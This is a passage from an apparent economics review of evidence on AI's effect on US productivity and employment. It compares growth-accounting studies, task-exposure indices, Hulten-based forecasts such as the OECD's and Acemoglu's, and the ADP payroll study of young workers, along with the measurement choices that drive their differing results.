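The data on software producers are rough as well. The statistics group software publishers with newspapers, and custom programming with the day-to-day running of computer systems. In the other direction, the production effect misses software that firms outside these industries write for their own use, which is much of the software they use. Bontadini and colleagues think the errors roughly offset each other. They also say that linking the acceleration firmly to AI would take more research, although they write in the abstract of their 2026 version that AI is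 "already materially affecting" official productivity measures.

### The Federal Reserve staff's view

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They focus on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images. They judge its effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate its spread.

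One reason to expect a small effect is that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Companies that make AI models have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but software is only about 6% of the business economy. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects later. An earlier Federal Reserve (2026) note from July likewise found limited signs of broad change in output and employment, while financial markets were reacting strongly to news about AI.

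Timing alone cannot show how much AI contributes to growth now. Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group points out that more Americans changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic, which also fits the start of the pickup. Moving workers into better-suited jobs can raise productivity, but the gain should fade once they have moved. Several more years of fast growth would therefore make AI a more convincing explanation relative to the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third-quarter figures.

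Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If statisticians count a price rise that reflects better quality as inflation, they understate real software output and productivity.

### Comparing sectors by how much AI they use

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up more in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this with the Census Bureau's 2025 survey, weighting firms by number of employees. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth (its own productivity growth times its share of all hours worked) changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25.

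Productivity growth increased more in sectors that used more AI, but with all sectors included, the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

Syverson rightly warns against relying on the second result. Retail may have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the growth of online shopping during the pandemic, but the high-adoption sectors may have too. Dropping only the sector that doesn't fit a pattern also tends to produce the pattern. Here, dropping one sector changes the estimate too much for it to support a legal threshold, because the two sides would argue over whether to include retail.

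The design has other limits. It weights sectors by size, so a one-point rise in growth in a sector with 10% of all hours counts the same as a five-point rise in a sector with 2%. The later period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so it includes gains that generative AI cannot have caused.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) examines one of the industries that uses AI most heavily. Since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than before and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector includes software publishers and data processing companies, so some of the gain may come from selling AI to the rest of the economy. That would be a production effect, and it would be little evidence of whether AI helps a law firm or a hospital.

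*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the same industry across states, which largely removes the effect of national shifts such as retail's move online. However, its figures on AI use come from 2025 and 2026, while those on output, jobs and earnings cover 2016 to 2024. A correlation between them could mean that AI helped, or that already thriving businesses adopted it first.

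### Adjusting for how hard the economy is working

When a restaurant fills its empty tables without adding waiters, its output per hour rises, even though the staff have learned nothing new. Economists call this an increase in utilisation, which usually rises when demand is strong and falls in a recession.

The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*, that starts from ordinary TFP and subtracts estimated changes in how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. Nobody measures these changes directly, so the method, which Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball developed, infers them from hours per worker. It assumes that a busy firm lengthens its hours and pushes its staff and machines harder at the same time.

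Business output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) attributes 1.3 percentage points of the recent 2.5% growth to capital investment and higher utilisation, nearly double their earlier contribution.

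That leaves about 1.2 points for everything else, mainly efficiency and workforce skills, compared with roughly 0.8 before. So about 0.6 points of the one-point speed-up came from investment and utilisation, and about 0.4 from the rest.

International Business Times took this to mean that much of the improvement may have little to do with AI, but that does not follow, because the investment includes the data centres. Only the utilisation part is plausibly separate from AI, and even there the AI boom may have made builders and power companies busier by raising demand. The adjustment could also overstate TFP growth. If AI let people finish their work in fewer hours, the method might count the shorter hours as slack.

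### The 2026 releases

The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) said the case for a revival had strengthened after the first-quarter release, and put trend productivity growth at 2.5%, the highest since the 1997–2005 boom. It used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for that quarter, which the Bureau later revised down.

Such revisions matter less for the trend. The largest of the year added 1.3 points to the third quarter's annual rate, which raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%. That adds a little under 0.1 points a year to average growth over the three and a half years since the start of 2023. But most private forecasters expected generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, so a single revision can be about as large as the low end of that range.

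The labour share has fallen while productivity has risen. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, reported a share of 52.9% for the second quarter, then the lowest since 1947, and it fell again in the third. Workers had been producing more all year without a matching rise in real pay. AI could cause this by replacing labour with machines, but so could anything else that makes output per hour grow faster than pay, such as higher profit margins.

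The fall in labor's share of income also raises the weight that growth accounts give to capital. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main AI hardware businesses as oligopolies with high margins. To the extent that capital's larger share is profit from market power, using it as a weight overstates how much machines added to output.

### Why the estimates disagree

The start date changes the size of the speed-up that AI is supposed to explain. Bontadini and colleagues compare 2017–24 with 2012–17 and find that annual productivity growth rose by 1.2 points, from 0.8% to 2.0%. Measured against the 1.5% average for 2005–22, the acceleration would be only about 0.5 points. Most of the 2017–24 period also came before ChatGPT, so Bontadini and colleagues largely agree with the Federal Reserve staff that the pickup began before generative AI spread.

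Estimates of AI's contribution to US productivity growth depend on what counts as AI. If it includes all software and software R&D, its contribution in 2017–24 was about 1.0 percentage point a year. Leaving R&D out of the capital that firms use lowers the figure to about 0.7, because about half of the use effect comes from R&D. Counting only the increase in software's contribution since 2012–17 gives 0.6. If AI means generative AI alone, its contribution was small, as Carollo and colleagues conclude, because firms had only about two years to use it before the end of 2024. The data support all of these figures, so a statute or treaty that referred to "AI's contribution to productivity growth" without defining it would let whoever did the accounting choose among them.

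The remaining gap comes from adjusting for utilisation and capital. Labour productivity includes the effect of new servers and of busier workers, while the San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP excludes both. That is why the bank's model gave much higher odds of a high-growth period when it used labour productivity than when it used TFP. A measure of AI's effect on US output per hour should include the effect of new servers and exclude changes in utilisation, but neither of these measures does both.

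More data would help, but slowly. The San Francisco Fed reran its model using only data up to 1997. The probability of a high-growth period was rising, more for labour productivity than for TFP, much as it has recently. Yet the model could not identify the start of a boom with confidence, although productivity growth had already started to pick up. The test also used today's revised data, so economists in 1997 had even less information.

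## Task-exposure indices and the forecasts built on them

An exposure index scores each occupation by how much AI could affect the work people do in it. Economists can put these scores into a short formula to forecast how much AI will add to productivity, and several of the best-known forecasts were made this way. Growth accounts instead divide up past growth in the whole economy.

### From tasks to a score

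Most indices begin with the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists nearly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. The most widely used index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, *Science*, 2024). It rates each task on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Other researchers mostly reuse the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced in 2023.

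*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rebuilds the index and describes its four possible task ratings. E0 means that AI offers no meaningful speed-up. E1 means that a general chatbot is enough to halve the time a task takes. E2 means that halving the time would require extra software built around the model, and E3 that it would require the ability to interpret images. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 or E3 task 0.5, and an E0 task 0. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

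The table works this through for an imaginary paralegal.

| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Score | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and contracts | 40% | E1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Searching the firm's own case files | 30% | E2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Meeting clients and witnesses | 20% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filing papers at the courthouse | 10% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | | 0.55 |

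The tasks and hours are invented, but the result is close to the 0.53 that paralegals have in the index by Eloundou and colleagues.

A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI will automate 55% of the job or save 55% of the time. If a chatbot halved the drafting time and changed nothing else, the paralegal would save 20% of the working week. Each task is also rated either 0 or 1. A task scores 0 if AI cuts the time it takes by 40%, and 1 whether AI halves that time or does the whole task. The index therefore stays the same when a model goes from halving the drafting time to writing the whole draft.

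An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues weighted core and supplementary tasks differently, researchers at Anthropic used estimates from the company's model Claude of how long each task takes, and Mouchel and colleagues used workers' survey answers about how often they do each task. If all four tasks in the example counted equally, the paralegal would score 0.375 instead of 0.55. Many studies and policy proposals would call an occupation "exposed" if it scored above a cut-off such as 0.5, so the choice of weights alone would change whether the paralegal counts as exposed.

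### How much credit for software that nobody has built

An E2 rating means that AI could speed up a task only in combination with other software. Much of that software did not exist in 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues counted such tasks as half exposed. No data can show that one half is the right weight. A weight of zero is defensible if the aim is to describe what AI can do for workers today, and a weight of one if the aim is to warn about the next decade.

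Mouchel and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the results. They had seven open-weight AI models re-rate every task using definitions written for the systems of 2026. Each model was given news and research passages about the task and told to split the task into parts and base its rating on the part that takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues released one index that weights the seven models equally and another that weights them to match how people use Claude. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

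| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | Eloundou and colleagues | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, weighted to match Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With GPT-4's ratings held fixed, the number of exposed workers ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on how much credit software-dependent exposure gets. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the software-dependent classes, E2 and E3, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven newer models also put more tasks in E1, the direct-exposure class, than GPT-4 did. The new indices therefore count more exposed workers than the old one when only direct exposure counts, and fewer when software-dependent exposure gets full credit. A law that paid for retraining in every occupation with an exposure score above 0.5 would need to specify the credit,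 since its cost could otherwise change more than tenfold.

### Abilities and usage

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a different kind of index in 2021. They scored how closely AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, relate to human abilities, such as understanding written text, and averaged those scores over the abilities each occupation requires. Because the index predates ChatGPT, later changes in jobs cannot have influenced it, which makes it attractive for comparisons over time. For example, *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026), a study of wages, uses it to separate highly exposed from less exposed occupations. The index's age also means that it contains no information about what today's systems turned out to be good at.

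A single score also combines exposure to different technologies. The OECD (2026) built an exposure measure from its own indicators of AI capability and found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. A warehouse worker can score low on an index of exposure to language models and still do work that robots could take over.

Usage-based indices record what people already do with AI, rather than opinions about what it can do. Anthropic's Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to the tasks in the Labor Department's database, and Microsoft researchers did something similar with conversations on Bing Copilot. But a task can be missing from these data because the people who do it use another product or because their employer has blocked chatbots.

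Usage measures still depend partly on the older ratings. The measure by Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory counts a task only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and GPT-4 gave it a score of at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 therefore scores zero, no matter how many people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks score above zero.

Across 756 occupations, the 2023 exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues have a correlation of 0.64 with Anthropic's usage measure, though some of that agreement is built in. Mouchel and colleagues tested the scores more strictly, using only tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed. Given one random task for which people use Claude and another for which they do not, the 2023 scores rank the first higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Newer ratings reach 64% to 67%.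 The 2023 scores separate physical from non-physical tasks much better, with a success rate of about 82%, but they are poor at predicting which desk work people will use a chatbot for.

Scores for single occupations are less reliable than the overall ranking. The old scores and the scores weighted to match Claude use rank occupations in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89. These changes have little effect on averages over hundreds of occupations. However, if a rule gave benefits to named occupations, every group just below the cutoff could challenge it.

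### Whose conversations

A usage index depends on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared the occupations behind Claude conversations with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but generate 32% of conversations in the consumer version and 52% in the version that businesses connect to their own software. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but generate 0.7% of conversations.

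Yin and Ogut then built the same exposure score ten times, changing only the source of the conversation data, and related each version to employment after ChatGPT's release. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer version, occupations one standard deviation more exposed lost 0.12 percentage points of employment relative to others. With the latest data, they lost 0.22 points. With data from Claude's business version, which comes from the same company and runs on the same family of models, the more exposed occupations appeared to gain employment.

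To correct for this, Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the occupational mix of the workforce. The estimated effect shrank by 93% for the Anthropic score and by 42% for Microsoft's, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. Reweighting cannot correct for bias within occupations, because nobody has representative data on which tasks people do in each one. Yin and Ogut have to assume that this bias runs in the same direction as the bias they can see. Even so, the 93% drop after a reasonable correction makes the original Anthropic estimate weak evidence.

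The bias also affects which workers would get help. In a hypothetical example from Yin and Ogut, a $10 billion retraining fund that followed the platform-based ranking would spend 39% of its money on occupations that the workforce-weighted ranking does not identify as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues found a related pattern when they fitted their index to Claude use. Only 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 4.7% under the 2023 ratings, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rose from 34.2% to 38.4%. Low-paid workers may have less access to AI tools, and a usage-based index counts lack of access as lack of exposure.

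Developers also influence these numbers unintentionally. Anthropic changed its prices and launched a coding product in 2025. Such changes bring in different users, so a public rule based on the company's logs would shift with its marketing.

### Ratings that go out of date

Employment studies from 2026 still use GPT-4's ratings from 2023, which describe chatbots that mostly answered questions in a text window. Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 definitions assume a system that plans, browses the web and works in the user's office software, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do. Their ratings may still be too low, because the seven models that produced them are much smaller than the leading systems they were assessing. Mouchel and colleagues designed the index so that anyone can rerun it, and they keep each dated version for comparison.

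The tasks in a job change over time, but most indices treat them as fixed throughout the period of study because the Labor Department resurveys occupations on a rolling five-year cycle. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead rated the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 on, they attribute 52% of the decline to firms advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, 39% to firms rewriting the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to the interaction of the two.

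Generative AI may explain both changes, but exposure peaked before ChatGPT's release, and the technology industry's hiring slump could also have reduced advertisements for highly exposed jobs. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for any exposure threshold. If firms respond to AI by cutting exposed tasks from their jobs, measured exposure falls as the effect grows, so a policy meant to start when average exposure passes a set level might never take effect.

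### What a ranking can support

An exposure index can rank occupations by how likely AI is to affect them, which helps researchers decide where to collect data and whom to survey. The broad ranking is stable enough for both uses. The index cannot show that AI has changed anything. The paralegal score of 0.55 would be the same whether every law firm had adopted AI or none had, and whether employment in the occupation had doubled or halved. To estimate an effect from the ranking, researchers need data on jobs, wages or output, and an identifying assumption about how the more and less exposed occupations would have changed without AI.

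One advantage of frozen ratings for lawmakers is that nobody can influence a score after it is published, but the law would rely on increasingly outdated information about the technology. Updating the ratings keeps them current but lets whoever runs the update change who qualifies.

### Hulten's theorem

To turn a ranking into a growth forecast, economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes one activity cheaper, economy-wide TFP rises by that activity's share of spending times the percentage cost saving. Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost by 10%. The country gets the same books for 0.2% of GDP less, and the accountants and computers this frees can produce something else of about the same value, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

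The formula is convenient because it requires no information about what the freed workers go on to make or how customers respond to lower prices. If prices reflect what things are worth and resources already go where they earn most, moving a few of them makes almost no further difference, so for small changes the initial saving is nearly the whole effect.

The share of activity affected by AI is exposure, the share AI could help with, multiplied by adoption, the fraction of that exposed activity in which firms use it. The exposure index estimates the first number. Multiplying both by the cost saving gives the forecast. With a cost saving of 30%, exposure of 20% and adoption of 30%, the gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8% over ten years. This is 0.18 percentage points a year.

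These are round numbers for illustration, but the method is the OECD's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, chose the three inputs as follows:

- The saving is 30%, an average of the three most precise estimates from studies of workers who used AI. Published gains run from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding.
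- Exposure comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, sector by sector. It is between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, software and professional services, and between about 10% and 30% in farming, mining and construction. The lower figures assume the language models of 2023, and the higher ones assume those models with added software.
- Adoption is the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. The projections follow the past spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium), or mobile phones (fast). They range from 30% to about 60% for the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and from 15% to 50% for France, Italy and Japan.

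Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest differences in them can change the forecast a lot. Raising adoption in the example from 30% to 60% doubles the forecast to 0.36 points a year. Raising exposure to 50% as well brings it to 0.9 points. All the values lie within the OECD's ranges, although 50% exposure would be high for a whole economy.

### The OECD's estimates

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, adjusts the simple product in two ways. The first raises the total, because cheaper legal or financial services also lower costs for the firms that buy them. The second lowers it, because customers may not want much more of a service just because it is cheaper. Spending then shifts towards activities that AI barely improves, such as construction or personal care, and their slow productivity growth counts for more in the average. Economists call this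 effect Baumol's growth disease. It is worst when the gains from AI stay in a few knowledge-intensive sectors.

Filippucci and colleagues forecast in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because firms that become more efficient also invest in more equipment per worker. The 2025 study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the United States and Britain, and at 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller knowledge-intensive sectors. The upper end of the forecast would be a large change, since labour productivity in the G7 grew by only 0.6% a year on average from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

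*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extended the estimates to all OECD and G20 countries using a model with imports and exports. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head. A country that uses little AI still gains when it imports cheaper services from countries that use a lot, but its own exporters in those industries become less competitive. A treaty that compared countries' gains from AI would have to specify whether to count income from other countries' AI.

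### The same formula, ten times the answer

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and forecast nearly 0.7 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's forecast with only one input replaced by Aghion and Bunel's.

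| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |
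| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | |

Several inputs contribute to the gap. Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their profitable share 2.2 times and their cost saving 1.5 times. Together with a small difference in labour's share, these ratios multiply to about 10. The exposed share contributes the most, nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which turns the product of the ratios into a sum.

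The disagreement over exposure resembles the earlier question about credit for software. GPT-4 rated 13.5% of tasks E1 and another 41% E2 or E3, so the exposed share is about 14% if only E1 tasks count and about 55% if all three categories count fully. These are shares of tasks, not of GDP, so they do not translate directly into either forecast. But they show that forecasters who agree about what AI can do now can still differ threefold on this input because they judge the future differently.

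Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision, which estimated what share of the work image-reading systems could do would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. Language models need far less custom engineering for each new use, so the figure is probably too low for them. It is also below the 30% of US firms that the OECD expects to use AI in core work by 2034 even on its slow path, although the OECD figure is a share of firms rather than tasks.

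The evidence on cost savings is better because it comes from experiments, but these cover a narrow set of tasks. Acemoglu distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks, in which success is simple to check, from hard-to-learn tasks that depend on context and judgment (International Center for Law & Economics, *AI Productivity and Labor*, 2026). Most experiments tested the easy kind, and Acemoglu expects smaller savings on the hard kind. That was a reasonable concern about the models of 2023, but the early experiments cannot show how far it still holds.

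The labour-share row reflects another disagreement. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, treats AI's savings as savings on labour, and therefore multiplies by labour's share. Filippucci and colleagues, writing for the OECD, reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer, so they count the whole 30% as a gain in TFP. Multiplying the earlier example by Aghion and Bunel's labour share of 57% would cut it from 0.18 percentage points a year to 0.10.

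Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year is close to the recent pickup of about 0.7 points in US productivity growth that Syverson calculated, but the match is not evidence for either figure. The forecast is for TFP, while the pickup is in labour productivity. The pickup also began before firms had generative AI, and if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, most of the gain would come later in the decade. More basically, the forecast uses no data on the economy after AI's arrival, so it cannot be used to determine how much of any later growth AI caused.

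### Where the formula fails

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's research institute, start from Hulten's theorem in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, people use it in 40% of cases, and it cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Labour earns 60% of income, so the TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. They assign no probability to this scenario or to the modest and extreme ones.

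The theorem holds exactly only for very small changes, and AI may bring large ones. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it free. If nobody wanted more bookkeeping, the country would save that 2% and no more. If people used the free bookkeeping in place of other things, the gain would be larger. The formula uses today's spending share, so it gives the same estimate in both cases.

In the model Korinek and colleagues use, the error is small. The exact gain is 2.9% instead of 3.2% in the middle scenario, and about 13.4% instead of 14.4% in the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. But the size and direction of the error depend on how easily cheaper tasks can replace others. Korinek and colleagues assume that cheaper tasks are poor substitutes, and note that some published estimates support this assumption and others don't.

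The formula also gives no weight to new tasks, because a product that does not exist yet has no share of today's spending. Past technologies created whole occupations, and some economists expect AI to do the same. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks, but in their model these only give displaced workers something to do and add no output of their own.

The formula also gives the same rise in TFP whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the cost saving is the same. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed by 2030, while in the modest one unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. The OECD's model assumes that the employed share of the population stays constant. Governments therefore cannot use a productivity forecast of this kind to predict job losses, or to set the level at which help for displaced workers should begin.

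Faster research is even harder to include, because the formula measures a one-off gain in the level of productivity, while AI that speeds up discovery could raise the growth rate for years. Korinek and colleagues add this channel by assuming that research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy does more research. Even in the extreme scenario, this channel makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than without AI, because discoveries take decades to accumulate and physical work still slows research. They regard their estimate as a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research.

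## The US payroll study of young workers: comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Economists usually use difference-in-differences to find out whether AI has changed employment in exposed occupations. The best-known such study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses US payroll records. It found that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

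### The formula and its assumption

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Taking the change within each group removes permanent differences between the groups, such as one being larger or better paid. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as a recession.

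The result is right only if the trends are parallel and the technology left the comparison group alone. Otherwise the estimate mixes three things:

estimate = effect on the exposed group − effect on the comparison group + difference between the trends the groups would have had anyway

If young people who fail to find office work become stock clerks or home health aides instead, the gap overstates the loss in the exposed occupations.

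### What happened in the payroll data

ADP, the largest US payroll processor, handles pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, limit the sample to full-time workers under 70 at firms that ADP observed every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divide the ranking into fifths.

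Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the series monthly, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the sample's employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%. The headline figure compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three, so the "AI-exposed" group includes about 57% of the young workers in the sample.

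Suppose there were 1,000 young workers in November 2022, 570 of them in exposed occupations and 430 in the rest. By June 2026 employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations, to 507, and grown by about 10% in the others, to 473. If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 627 young workers. The 507 they had is 19% below that (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

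The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the assumption that exposed occupations would have grown by 10% without AI. If they would have grown by only 2%, the shortfall would be 13%, and if they would have shrunk by 11% anyway, it would be zero. The payroll records don't show which of these counterfactuals is right.

Older workers provide a partial check on whether a slump in whole occupations, such as software development, explains the results for young workers. Such a slump should also reduce jobs for 40-year-olds, but employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%, much like employment in other occupations.

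Total employment, by contrast, grew by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in November 2022, so even if AI had destroyed one job for each of the 120 "missing" workers per 1,000, the loss would be about 0.9% of the sample's employment. A relative gap cannot establish that AI destroyed all of those jobs, since some of the 120 may be working elsewhere.

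The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not from these workers leaving faster than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm and a separation when one disappears. Separation rates have fallen since 2022 in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations.

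The most direct link to AI comes from data on how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate occupations in which users mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work alongside the model. Employment of young workers grew about 10 points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the first measure, while the second measure made no significant difference for them. Interest rates and pandemic schooling would not obviously produce that pattern. But the usage data have the biases that Yin and Ogut found in Claude conversations.

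Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have measured AI's effect, although they kept the phrase "Employment Effects" in the title. In a short 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

### Why the headline went from 13% to 19%

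The headline gap has risen with each version of the study, partly because the measure changed.

| Version | Data up to | Headline gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression adjusting for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression adjusting for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, no adjustment |

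Under the August 2026 measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Of the six-point rise in the headline figure, four points therefore come from a widening of the gap and two from the change in measure.

The older regression compared occupations inside the same firm in the same month. If a software company cut a tenth of its staff in every occupation, the cut would not affect the estimate. This protects against one kind of false result, which could arise if young workers in exposed occupations happened to work at firms that were struggling for other reasons. The within-firm result was one of the six main facts in the November 2025 version.

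It has since weakened. The August 2025 version put the relative decline at 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth (a log point is roughly a percent). Applying the same rules to the current data gives 5.3 log points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had meanwhile improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own records, and they report that the within-firm estimates are the most sensitive to these changes.

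They deserve credit for publishing this comparison, but it makes the number harder to use. A benefit triggered by a 15% gap would have started in 2025 on either measure then available. It would not have started on the current within-firm estimates, which are 7 log points for the most exposed fifth and 11 for the next under looser sample rules.

### Adding controls

To test other explanations for the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared about 600 occupations. They calculated how much employment of young workers grew in each occupation from November 2022 to June 2026, then measured how far the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind the least exposed fifth. They then added controls, which in effect limit the comparison to occupations that are alike in some other respect.

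| Controls | Gap for ages 22–25 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8.0 points are no longer statistically significant. This does not show that the effect is zero, because the 95% confidence interval in the last row, about −19 to +3, includes both no gap and the full original gap. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.1 with all three controls.

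The most important dispute about the study is whether to control for education. Suppose students who went through college during the pandemic learned less, and employers hired fewer of them as a result. Graduate occupations would then have cut young workers with or without AI. Since these occupations are also the ones exposed to AI, leaving out education would attribute the pandemic's effect to AI. Education would be a confounder, and the estimate with the control, 9.1, would be closer to the truth than the estimate without it, 17.9.

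Suppose instead that AI is best at what colleges teach, the formal knowledge found in textbooks and manuals. An occupation's degree share would then measure how much of its work AI can do, and might capture exposure that the 2023 scores miss. Controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study, even though AI did not cause the degree shares, which date from 2017.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. This is a fair way to show how much the results depend on education, but AI's true effect could lie outside the range because of other confounders.

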